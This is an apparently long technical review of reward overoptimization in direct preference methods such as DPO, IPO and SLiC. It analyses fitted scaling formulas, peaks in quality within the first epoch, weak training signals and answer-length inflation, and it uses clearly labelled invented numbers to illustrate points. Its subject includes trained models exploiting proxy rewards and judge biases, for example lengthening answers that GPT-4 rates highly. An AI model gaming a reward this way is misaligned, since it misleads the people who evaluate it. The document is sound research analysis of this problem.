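In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues repeat the test with Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (Anthropic-HH). For that dataset, people chose the better of two replies in a conversation with an AI assistant, judging either helpfulness or how well the replies avoided harm. The task is much more varied than summarising Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues trained the model with several values of β and plotted the GPT-4 win rate against KL. They report the same trade-off as in the Pythia runs and conclude that overoptimization is not specific to one model or dataset.

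The check supports that conclusion for DPO and SLiC but omits IPO, whose behaviour was the least certain result of the main sweep. It also uses a single model size, so it doesn't test whether larger models decline later. It changed both the model and the data, which helps show that the pattern is general, but if the curves had come out differently, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

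The largest Pythia model in the sweep had 6.9 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues list larger models as work beyond their resources. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studied the same problem with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't extend the trend to larger models. Many current open models are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters, and the size results are weak evidence about them.

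### Why more drift could lower quality

Gao and colleagues blamed most of the decline in quality during reinforcement learning on answers unlike those the reward model had trained on. Rafailov and colleagues argue that direct alignment algorithms have the same problem, even though they train on a fixed set of answers and never score a new one.

The weakness described earlier for IPO applies to all three losses. If the log-probability of both answers to a prompt falls by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to text outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, two of which are in the dataset, each preferred to the other once. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, any model that gives equal probability to the two in the dataset minimizes the DPO loss. It could give them 50% each, or 1% each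 and 98% to the third answer.

They turn this into a general proposition. One condition is that the model's probabilities for answers in the dataset can change without changing any margin. They describe this condition as the harder one to meet and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. But any dataset of pairs meets it, because lowering the log-probabilities of all the answers to one prompt by the same amount leaves every margin unchanged. Conflicting preferences matter instead because, without them, DPO's loss can keep falling as the margin grows and may never reach a minimum.

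The proposition shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem in which a small recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, which allows 27 sequences. They first trained the network on three example sequences, then gave it one preference between two of them. They trained it with each of the three losses at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Training generally moved much of the probability to sequences outside the preference data, often to just a few of them. Under IPO and SLiC, the probability of the sequences in the preference pair could fall substantially. DPO sometimes kept much of its probability on the preferred sequence, but its results were noisy, including in three more runs at β = 0.1.

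Rafailov and colleagues say that their toy problem deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data. It also has no measure of quality, so it shows probability moving to sequences that the preference doesn't cover, but not that those sequences are worse. In a summarisation model they plausibly would be, since nothing in training has judged the quality of text that no one compared. Other researchers have also observed DPO lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers in real language models, which means that the probability of other text must rise.

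A second argument explains why a small β might make things worse. It treats writing an answer as a series of choices, one token at a time, and gives each partial answer a value V, which estimates how much reward the best continuations will bring:

V = β · log Σ π_ref(y) · exp(q(y)/β)

The sum covers every possible next token y, and q(y) is the estimated reward from choosing y and continuing from there. Many of these tokens never follow that partial answer in the training data, so their q values are guesses.

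Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. The correct q is 0 for both, but the model wrongly estimates 1 for the rare token. With β = 1, V is 0.017, close to the average of the estimates, so the mistake has little effect. With β = 0.1, V rises to 0.54, and with β = 0.01 it is 0.95. A small β makes V behave like a maximum, favoring the token with the most inflated estimate. The error then passes back into the value of earlier tokens. Researchers have long known this failure from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past choices.

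This explanation fits the hump, because the mistakes should matter little while β is large and dominate as β shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues offer it as an interpretation. They did not run an experiment to separate it from the simpler account, in which probability shifts to unseen answers because the loss does not prevent it.

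## Fitting the 2022 formula to the win rates

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Scaling Laws*, covers its fitted curves in one short passage. They used the logarithmic formula that Gao and colleagues had applied to reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d), but replaced the gold reward with the GPT-4 win rate against the dataset's summaries. They report, with some surprise, that the formula accurately relates drift, d, to win rate.

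Rafailov and colleagues judged accuracy by the root-mean-square error, the typical vertical distance between the measured win rates and the fitted curve. The logarithmic form had half the error of a quadratic in KL. They point out that it had about the same error as a quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling. The win rates therefore support a hump on the d axis, but the two 2022 formulas fit them about equally well.

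### Why the two formulas fit equally well

All the forms are scaled to peak at the same drift d* and the same height H above the starting point. With x = d/d*, the logarithmic form is H·x(1 − log x) and the quadratic in d is H·x(2 − x). Because KL is d², a quadratic in KL becomes H·x²(2 − x²). The table gives the gain in win-rate points over the reference model when H is 20.

| Drift as a multiple of d* | Logarithmic form | Quadratic in d | Quadratic in KL |
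|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 17.8 | 15.0 | −11.3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 0 | −160 |

The first two forms differ by 1.9 points at half the peak drift and by 2.8 points at one and a half times the peak drift. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error of a single run's win rate, which is about 3.1 points. The gap grows to 12 points at twice the peak drift, where the KL is four times its value at the peak.

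The quadratic in KL is a much weaker alternative. It rises slowly at first, because KL is even smaller than the drift d when d is small, and it falls sharply soon after the peak. It therefore fits poorly to any data that rise quickly and fall gradually. Halving its error is good evidence that d is a better axis than KL, but little evidence about the exact shape of the curve on that axis.

The two forms in d are harder to separate by experiment than even the 12-point gap suggests, because the two fitted curves need not share a peak. Suppose the logarithmic form is exactly right and seven runs land at evenly spaced drifts from 0.25 to 1.75 times d*. The best-fitting quadratic then peaks 10% further out and 7% higher than the true curve, and its typical distance from that curve is only 1.7 points. If ten runs reach 2.5 times d*, where the KL is about six times its value at the peak, the typical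 distance is still only 2.5 points.

The runs therefore need to go far past the peak, but that alone is probably not enough. With 2,560 prompts per run instead of 256, the standard error would be about 1 point, and a gap of that size would be easy to see. The 1B Pythia model is the best candidate for such a test because its drift is large and its decline starts early. The 6.9B model trained with IPO is the worst, because any decline in its fitted curve comes mostly from the formula.

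The choice of formula also affects the estimate of how much KL is too much. In the seven-run example, the quadratic peaks at 20% more KL than the true curve, though its overall error is barely larger. Any of the power laws between the two forms would presumably also fit the 2024 data.

Rafailov and colleagues also drew the logarithmic form through their plots against forward KL. For that axis they took the average log-ratio on the preferred summaries in held-out data, reversed its sign and took the square root. They describe the pattern as close to the one on the ordinary axis. This adds less support than it seems to, because the formula keeps its shape when we stretch the axis. If we replace d by c·d, then

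c·d(a − b·log(c·d)) = d(a′ − b′·log d), with a′ = c(a − b·log c) and b′ = c·b

A hump-shaped curve that fits the win rates on one axis fits them exactly as well on any axis proportional to it. The two kinds of KL aren't proportional in general, but to the extent that they rise together, good fits on both aren't independent evidence for the formula.

### Where the curve starts

The formula gives zero at d = 0. The 2022 data matched this because Gao and colleagues shifted every gold score so that the initial model averaged zero. When they compared language models of two sizes, which started at different quality, they also plotted a version with every run starting from zero. The win rate at d = 0 is not zero, because the reference model already wins some comparisons, probably a different share at each of the three Pythia sizes.

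Rafailov and colleagues print the formula without a constant, and they don't mention subtracting the reference model's win rate or fitting an offset. They built on the public DPO code and list their training settings in detail, but they don't describe how they fitted the curves.

The fit depends heavily on whether the curve starts at the reference model's win rate or at zero. Suppose the reference model wins 35% of comparisons and the best trained model wins 55%, at d* = 4, a KL of 16 nats. If the curve starts at 35%, the peak is 20 points high, and the logarithmic form predicts a fall of 7.7 points at twice the peak drift. If the curve starts at zero, the peak is 55 points high and the predicted fall is 21 points. In the logarithmic form, the curvature at the peak is H/d*², where H is the peak height, so the curve that starts at zero bends 2.75 times as sharply there.

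The formula without an offset also starts at zero and stays below the reference model's own win rate until d reaches about 1.1, a KL of 1.25 nats. Win rates this low are impossible when d is very small. By Pinsker's inequality, a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, such as the win rate, can change by at most d/√2. At d = 0.1 the trained model must therefore win between 28% and 42% of comparisons, but the formula gives about 6%.

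The reported errors are some evidence of what Rafailov and colleagues did. The table gives the expected error, in win-rate points, for three formulas under three treatments of the starting point. The calculation uses the invented curve from 35% to 55%, with seven runs between 0.25 and 1.75 times d* as before, and assumes that the logarithmic form is exactly right. Each figure combines the formula's misfit with a sampling error of 3.1 points, and ignores the small part of the noise that any fit absorbs.

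| Formula | Start fixed at 35% | Start fixed at 0% | Start left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic form | 3.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Quadratic in d | 3.6 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| Quadratic in KL | 7.4 | 23.5 | 3.4 |

Only the first column resembles the published result, in which the quadratic in KL had twice the error of the logarithmic form and the quadratic in d had about the same error as the logarithmic form. With every start left free, the quadratic in KL does nearly as well as the others. With every start fixed at zero, the quadratic in d does much worse than the logarithmic form. Giving a constant to the two quadratics but not to the logarithmic form would have made the logarithmic form the worst of the three.

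I guess from this that the 2024 fits started from the reference model's win rate, or something close to it, and that the printed formula omits the shift. This is only a guess, because the curve is invented and a different spread of drifts would change the numbers. Anyone reusing the formula should measure the reference model's win rate on the same prompts and fit the formula to the gain over that rate.

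### A win rate is not a reward

Gold reward is unbounded, but a win rate must lie between 0% and 100%. The logarithmic form falls without limit past its peak, so at a large enough drift it predicts a negative win rate.

Fitting the formula to win rates instead of rewards hardly matters when win rates are near 50%. The Bradley–Terry curve σ, which turns a difference in reward into a chance of winning, is close to a straight line between 35% and 55%, where its slope changes by only about 10%. In that range the win rate behaves like a rescaled reward, which may partly explain why the formula worked at all.

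The win rate falls more slowly as it nears zero. A model that loses 1 unit of reward against an equally good opponent drops from a 50% win rate to 27%. Losing a second unit takes it to 12%, and a third to 5%. If reward fell along a quadratic, the win rate would fall more gently than a quadratic and look more like the logarithmic form. The floor at zero therefore distorts the runs far past the peak, which are the ones that could separate the two formulas. It would be better to fit the log-odds of winning, log(w/(1 − w)), which has no limits, and convert back afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues don't describe doing this.

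A second difference is that the average reward depends on how bad the bad answers are, while the win rate depends mostly on how many there are. Suppose training leaves 95% of a model's summaries unchanged and lowers the reward of the other 5% by 20 units each. The average reward falls by 1 unit, but the win rate against an opponent as good as the original model falls only from 50% to 47.5%. If every summary had lost 1 unit instead, the average reward would have fallen by the same amount, but the win rate would have fallen to 27%.

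The same drift could produce a steep decline in gold reward and a shallow one in win rate, or two similar declines, depending on how the damage is spread over prompts. A value of b fitted to win rates therefore isn't comparable with one fitted to reward-model scores, even after rescaling. The value fitted to win rates also depends on the comparison answers. If they were much weaker, every model would win nearly always and the hump would flatten.

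In either case, the formula describes averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The selected answer's gold score was −0.52 at n = 1, 0.48 at n = 10 (a sponge), −0.34 at n = 100 and 0.55 at n = 30,000 (an answer about potholes). A smooth hump appears only when many such uneven sequences are averaged.

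### What a scaling law would need

A curve that fits the data becomes a scaling law when its coefficients change in a regular way with something the developer controls, such as model size, so that results from small experiments predict larger ones. The 2022 coefficients did this, and the best-of-n formula also held at KL values not used to fit it. But two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was near chance, did not follow the trend, and Gao and colleagues left them out.

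Rafailov and colleagues describe a and b as constants that depend on the size of the dataset and the number of parameters. They report no values for either, so readers cannot check how a and b vary across the three Pythia sizes. Every run used the same number of preference pairs, so the runs cannot show the effect of dataset size. The paper compares the errors without giving their size. "Half the error" could mean 3 points against 6, which would be about as good as 256 prompts allow, or 8 against 16, which would be a poor fit. It is also unclear whether the comparison pools all the curves or holds for each one.

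With values for the coefficients, a reader could test the law. In the logarithmic form, b = H/d* and a = b(1 + log d*), so the invented peak of 20 points at d* = 4 has b = 5 and a = 11.9. In the 2022 reinforcement-learning pattern, a stayed the same and only b fell as the reward model grew. If direct alignment followed that pattern and a larger model peaked at d* = 5, its b would have to be 4.6 and its peak gain 22.9 points. A measured gain of 15 would count against the law.

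The 2024 data may not be good enough for this. Consider the case of seven runs, spaced as before, with a sampling error of 3.1 points each. If the logarithmic form and the starting point are both right, a fit determines the height of the peak to within about 3 points either way, but it determines the position poorly. For a true peak at 16 nats, the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 26 nats. The standard error of b is about 16%, so a difference in b between two model sizes would be clear only if it exceeded 40%.

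Including the four intermediate checkpoints from each run would raise the number of points on a curve from 7 to 35, which could more than halve these intervals. This works only if checkpoints from runs with different β all lie on one curve. Tang and colleagues' plots suggest that they roughly do for DPO, but a pooled fit assumes this.

Rafailov and colleagues also did not test how well the formulas predict win rates outside the fitted range. They could have fitted each formula to the runs with the least drift and compared its predictions with the remaining runs, as Gao and colleagues had done. This would have taken little extra work, since the models were already trained. The test would have been particularly informative because the logarithmic and quadratic forms give similar values around the peak but different values beyond it.

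Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training, which shows what published coefficients would be good for. Suppose a developer divides a total drift d into k equal rounds and gathers new data for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

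d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the predicted gain from fresh data. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for large k, because each round then covers a very short distance, where the formula is unreliable. It can also fail for large k when fitted to win rates, because they cannot exceed 100%. With b = 5 and d = 4, two rounds would raise the invented peak of 55% by 14 points to 69%, but ten rounds would raise it by 46 points to 101%.

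Aouad and colleagues' test of their 2026 law for the amount of preference data shows how much work it takes to choose between formulas. They gave each candidate the same two free parameters, a constant and a slope, so no formula gained from extra flexibility or suffered from a badly placed start. They reported the fit of every candidate and tested the differences prompt by prompt, correcting for the number of comparisons. Even with 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts, they could not settle the choice for the smallest reward model. They cite the 2024 sweep for its inverted-U shape but do not use its fitted formula.

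At least one other study of direct alignment algorithms, from 2025, refitted the logarithmic form to results from a Llama model, with a reward model as judge.

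## Peaks inside the first epoch and the training signals that miss them

Rafailov and colleagues tested their models during the epoch as well as at its end. Among the 6.9B models, the runs with wide KL budgets reached their best win rates after 25% of the data, then declined while KL kept rising. The 1B and 2.8B models showed the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the early peaks to "wider KL budgets" in the main text but to a "low KL budget" in an appendix caption, presumably meaning runs with a small β in both places.

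### What the timing means

Each run made about 720 updates. The learning rate rose over the first 150, so early updates moved the model less than later ones. The last column of the table therefore counts an update at half the full learning rate as half an update. The table assumes the tests came a quarter of an epoch apart, as the 25% figure suggests, and the learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up.

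| Share of the epoch | Updates | Pairs seen | Equivalent full-rate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 180 | 23,000 | 105 |
| 50% | 360 | 46,000 | 285 |
| 75% | 540 | 69,000 | 465 |
| 100% | 720 | 92,000 | 645 |

At the 25% mark, the runs had made only 30 updates at the full learning rate. By the measure in the last column, they had done about 16% of the epoch's training.

The tests locate the peak only roughly. If the win rate has a single peak and the earliest test gives the highest value, the peak could lie anywhere from the start of training, including the warm-up, to the second test at update 360. The true peak could also be higher than any measured win rate.

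Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because a run with the same true win rate at all four tests would still score highest on the earliest one a quarter of the time. The early peak is convincing because it appeared in most of the wide-budget runs, across three losses and three model sizes.

Memorisation is an unlikely cause of the decline, because the model saw each pair only once. In ordinary supervised learning, a model often gets worse on new examples because it has made many passes over the same training data. Here, the summaries got worse after the first 23,000 pairs, while the model was training on 69,000 new ones.

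The 2022 reward models, by contrast, gave better gold scores when trained on more distinct comparisons. In a direct alignment algorithm, each new pair adds information but also pushes the model further from the reference. With a small β, that push weakens slowly as the margin grows. The slope of DPO's loss falls to half its starting value when the margin reaches about 1.1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1 and 110 at β = 0.01.

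The 25% figure also depends on the learning rate. At a tenth of the rate, the same runs would probably have peaked later in the epoch or not at all. The result shows that one epoch can be too long, but developers can't reuse 25% as a stopping point.

### Ranking accuracy and training loss

Having GPT-4 judge summaries throughout training is expensive, so developers would like to detect the peak with cheaper metrics. Two candidates are the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. Researchers often evaluate ordinary reward models by this accuracy.

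Rafailov and colleagues compared both with the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but it came entirely from model size. Larger models rank pairs more accurately and also write better summaries, so pooling the three sizes produces a correlation even if accuracy can't separate good runs from bad ones at any single size. These invented numbers show how large the effect can be:

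| Model size | Ranking accuracy of three runs | Win rates of the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 60%, 61%, 62% | 30%, 36%, 30% |
| 2.8B | 63%, 64%, 65% | 44%, 50%, 44% |
| 6.9B | 66%, 67%, 68% | 48%, 54%, 48% |

The correlation is 0.85 across all nine runs but zero within each size, so it would not help a developer choose between checkpoints of one model.

The training loss was no more useful, unlike in pre-training and instruction tuning, where a lower loss usually means a better model. Part of the problem is that losses from runs with different β aren't on the same scale. A pair with a margin of 10 has a DPO loss of 0.313 at β = 0.1 and 0.474 at β = 0.05, although the model ranks the pair equally well. But this can't explain why the loss is a poor guide within a single run, where β is fixed.

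The sweep can't rule out a relation between accuracy and quality, because it measured accuracy on 256 held-out prompts, which gives an accuracy of 65% a standard error of 3 points. Suppose that, across runs at one model size, true accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, the true win rate has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Sampling error would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.28, which is hard to see in a scatter plot.

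Other experiments support the practical conclusion, though. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models with DPO on chat data and tracked the loss on held-out pairs. Higher losses went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss, a standard safeguard against overfitting, would have missed the checkpoint with the best win rate.

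### Why the loss can stay the same while quality falls

Rafailov and colleagues' three-answer example shows how this can happen. One preference in the dataset favours y1 over y2 and the other favours y2 over y1, so the DPO loss is lowest whenever y1 and y2 have equal probabilities, regardless of the probability of the unrated y3. In the table, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/3.

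| Probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 | DPO loss per pair | Log-ratio of y1 to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.693 | −3.51 |

If y1 and y2 are decent answers and y3 is nonsense, the model in the second row is good and the model in the third row is terrible. Both models have the same loss and rank y1 and y2 the same way, and only the log-ratio in the last column distinguishes them.

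The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because with real summaries almost all the probability is on unrated ones before training begins. A summary with a log-probability of −60 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Preference training therefore mostly moves probability from some unrated summaries to others. This helps if the summaries that gain probability share whatever made the preferred ones good, and hurts otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a little of this extrapolation may be necessary to reach the best model, but too much can make the model worse. This fits the hump, although they didn't measure which summaries gained probability at each stage.

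### The likelihood of the preferred answers

During training with these methods, the probability of the preferred answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this is expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble what it already writes. The average log-ratio over them is then roughly the negative of the forward KL, which has to fall as the model moves away from the reference.

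The argument is weaker when the preferred answers are better than what the reference model typically writes, because the trained model could then move away from the reference and still raise the probability of those answers.

In the sweep, quality is hump-shaped against the likelihood of the preferred summaries, as it is against forward KL, so quality improved during the early fall in likelihood. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that falling likelihood isn't necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement. The second claim goes too far, because they didn't test whether models could improve with the likelihood held up.

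Likelihood is also an awkward warning signal. It measures how far the model has moved, but a developer can't use it to tell whether the model has passed the peak unless someone has already found the peak for a similar model and dataset.

### Closer measurements on larger models

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (October 2024), Shi, Land and colleagues studied the same question as the sweep on Reddit summaries, but with larger models and more frequent tests. They trained two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on two datasets. The public UltraFeedback dataset supplied 62,600 training pairs, with answers from a range of language models. A private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs covered conversations in several languages, code, safety and other tasks.

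The experiments used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each. The hinge loss is closer to the original 2023 version of SLiC than the one in the 2024 sweep is, but its second term discourages the model from making the preferred answers less likely than they were under the reference model.

Each run lasted at most one epoch, about 1,960 updates on UltraFeedback at a batch size of 32. Shi and colleagues monitored the runs every 50 updates, or about 2.6% of the epoch, so they could follow the curves far more closely than Rafailov and colleagues could.

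The gold judge was a private reward model, which scored the trained model's answers to 433 prompts against answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. Shi and colleagues converted each score difference into a probability of winning and averaged these probabilities. This average is less noisy than a count of wins, but it reflects any biases in the reward model.

On UltraFeedback, the win probability fell in runs where the margin between preferred and rejected answers grew too large, especially with DPO and IPO after about 1,000 updates (32,000 pairs), roughly halfway through the epoch. The peak learning rate was 10 to 20 times higher than in the 2024 sweep, so the update counts at which quality peaked aren't comparable, but both studies found a decline before the model had seen all the data once.

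Quality again peaked at an intermediate likelihood. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line and a quadratic to the win probability as a function of the log-likelihood of the preferred answers. The quadratic's root-mean-square error was 24% lower than the line's for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B model. Only a small part of this gain comes from the quadratic's extra coefficient. A separate correlation test reported for the same two models implies about 97 and 49 data points, and with that many points an extra coefficient fitted to pure noise would reduce the error by only about 1%.

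The best results usually came at intermediate likelihoods, and the best model was not the one with the highest likelihood for preferred answers and the lowest for rejected ones. This is stronger evidence for a hump than a better quadratic fit, which shows that the relationship bends but not that it turns downward.

Some developers try to prevent the fall in likelihood by changing the loss. The loss for Llama 3.1, for example, includes a term that rewards the model for giving the preferred answers high probability. Shi and colleagues added this term to DPO at four strengths and three values of β. Quality barely changed when the term had little effect on likelihood, and when the effect was larger, too high a likelihood could still keep the model from reaching its best quality. The term therefore helps control likelihood but does not eliminate overoptimization.

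The best likelihood for the preferred answers also depends on the task. On two sets of 3,610 and 7,993 factual questions, the models recalled facts better when this likelihood was higher. Conversation and creative tasks benefited from the more varied output that came with a somewhat lower likelihood.

A similar difference appears in agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on a benchmark of such tasks. The margin and ranking accuracy were poorer guides for choosing a checkpoint than whether the preferred answer's log-ratio was positive. A negative log-ratio meant that the model had become less likely than the reference to produce that answer. One overfitted configuration's score on banking tasks fell to 0.01.

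In the Reddit sweep, a moderate fall in the same log-ratio accompanied better summaries. The two findings are compatible if the harm from the fall depends on how many good answers a prompt has. A post has many good summaries, so a model can switch from one to another without a drop in quality, whereas a banking request may have only one correct action.

### Warning signs in the model's output

Shi and colleagues propose two signals that track the decline better than the loss does, both based on the model's ten most likely tokens at each step. One is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over those ten. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, often peaking at the same time as win probability. Shi and colleagues think the preferred answers' tokens had by then become less likely than other tokens among the ten.

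In the hinge runs, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the ten most likely tokens shrank. The model then picked unlikely tokens more often, which can cause problems such as switching languages mid-answer.

These signals are attractive because they can be computed without a judge. But Shi and colleagues identified them from the same kind of curves that the signals are supposed to predict, and they needed different signals for different losses, which makes it easier to find a match after the fact. They suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold. The real test would be to fix that threshold in advance and apply it to new runs. The entropy scale is also unclear, because Shi and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give a maximum of 3.32 for ten tokens, but a footnote gives the maximum as 1.

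### Runs that improved beyond one epoch

The best-known exception to the early peak predates the sweep. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback for one to three epochs. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly. This suggests that a network can fit each pair separately, which is the case where Azar and colleagues' concern about DPO is justified.

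More training still helped. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions on which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 prompts.

| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are a little over one point, so the 4.5-point gain between one and three epochs of DPO is probably real. It appeared only when the model had been through a single epoch of supervised fine-tuning. When Tunstall and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for longer, extra DPO training made the model worse.

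Slow training can't explain Zephyr's late improvement. Its peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as in the Reddit sweep, and its three epochs at a batch size of 32 come to about 6,000 updates. If the learning rate fell steadily to zero after warm-up, those updates equal about 3,000 at the full rate, nearly 30 times as many as the wide-budget Reddit runs had made at the 25% mark. The two projects used different optimizers and batch sizes, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

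Several other differences could matter. Mistral 7B is a much stronger model than the Pythia models. UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request. Each of its pairs contrasts the best of four answers with a random one of the other three, so the differences may be easier to learn than those between two summaries. Zephyr used β = 0.1, and the early peaks in the sweep came from the least restrained runs. Tunstall and colleagues didn't report KL, so we can't tell where on the hump their model was.

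Using GPT-4 as the judge may also have hidden a decline. GPT-4 scored the answers in the training data and then judged the trained model, so errors it made in both roles would look like improvements. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long but possibly wrong answers, as well as models trained on its own outputs.

Other DPO projects have reported gains or plateaus after the first epoch. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), researchers trained a 7B model to avoid a forbidden topic. Its success rate rose from 65.6% to 80.2% in the first epoch, then to 81.2% and 82.8% in the next two. They suspect their high β of 0.5 kept the later gains small. Their measure covers only this behaviour, so it couldn't reveal damage to the model's other abilities.

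The objection about judges applies less to the forecasting experiments in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), because forecasts are checked against real events. Two 14B models trained with DPO at β = 0.1 stopped improving at the fourth and fifth epochs. Such late plateaus are hard to reconcile with a general rule that DPO peaks within the first epoch.

The 2026 experiments by Barla and colleagues link these results to the Reddit sweep. They also trained on UltraFeedback, and one of their starting points was a published version of Zephyr's supervised model. For every model they tried, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Zephyr's three epochs may therefore have ended before the decline began. The peak may not come at the same epoch for Zephyr, though, because Tunstall and colleagues trained the whole network,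 while Barla and colleagues trained only small add-on weight matrices and froze the rest.

Barla and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they split the pairs into separate subsets, trained one model on each, and favoured answers that all the models found probable. With enough models, the win rate rose and then levelled off. We would expect this if DPO's win rate declines because each model drifts towards unrated answers that the others don't share. But each model also trained on fewer pairs and so made fewer updates per epoch, which alone could have delayed a decline.

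These experiments show that the number of epochs is a poor guide to when a run will peak. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) tested a dense grid of DPO settings on several sizes of one model family and reached a similar view about DPO's settings in general. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset didn't carry over to another. They recommend tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation goal, and found that short trial runs can greatly reduce the compute this takes.

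## How longer answers relate to the decline

Models usually write longer answers after DPO than before it, and the growth starts early in training, around when many win rates peak. If the longer answers are worse, length could explain part of the decline. It could also hide the decline, because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher whether or not they are better.

### How much longer the answers become

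Park, Ermon and colleagues measured the effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2024), three months before the Reddit sweep. The two teams overlapped and used the same code, TL;DR data and 2.8B Pythia model, so their results aren't fully independent. Park and colleagues trained models on TL;DR and on Anthropic-HH at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each.

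| Dataset | Mean length, preferred (tokens) | Mean length, rejected (tokens) | Standard deviation, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 13.9 |
| Anthropic-HH | 79.6 | 75.7 | 74.0 |

The preferred answers are only 8% longer than the rejected ones on TL;DR and 5% longer on Anthropic-HH. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets, and many were longer than almost any answer in the training data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

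Part of this amplification follows from the objective itself. Suppose that people's reward for a summary rises by a small amount c with each extra token, and that the reference model's summary lengths follow a normal curve with standard deviation s. The preferred summary in a pair is then longer by about c·s² tokens on average. The best model under the objective multiplies each summary's probability by exp(c·length/β), which raises the average length by c·s²/β. This gives a simple rule:

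extra length = (average length gap in the pairs)/β

The gap on TL;DR is 2.7 tokens, so the rule predicts 5 extra tokens at β = 0.5, 27 at β = 0.1 and 54 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.1 the average summary would have about 64 tokens, roughly two standard deviations above the dataset's average. Few of the comparisons involve summaries that long. People may well prefer 40 tokens to 35 without preferring 90 to 64, but a model that extends the trend in a straight line would favor the longer summary in both cases.

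### A loss that charges for length

To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted a charge of α per token from the reward in the original objective. This α is unrelated to the coefficients of the fitted curves. The best model is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens. Solving for r and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the length-regularised DPO loss:

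−E[log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (α|y_w| − α|y_l|))]

The first two terms are βΔ, as in ordinary DPO. The last term attributes part of each preference to length, so the model has to learn only the rest. With α = 0.05 and a preferred summary 10 tokens longer than the rejected one, the slope of the loss at the start of training is 0.38β, compared with 0.5β in ordinary DPO. If the preferred summary is 10 tokens shorter, the slope is 0.62β, about 65% steeper than when it is 10 tokens longer.

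Each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability under the optimal model by α/β nats, where α is the length penalty. At α = 0.05, this is 0.5 nats when β = 0.1 and 5 nats when β = 0.01. The same α therefore penalizes length much more in runs with a small β, which have a larger KL budget.

The penalty kept the regularised models' answers only slightly longer than the reference model's and within the range of lengths in the training data. The simple rule predicts that α ≈ 0.014 would cancel the lengthening on TL;DR and that a larger value would make summaries shorter than the reference model's, but at α = 0.05 they were still a little longer. Either the runs stopped well short of the optimum, or something besides the data's mild preference for length also makes answers longer.

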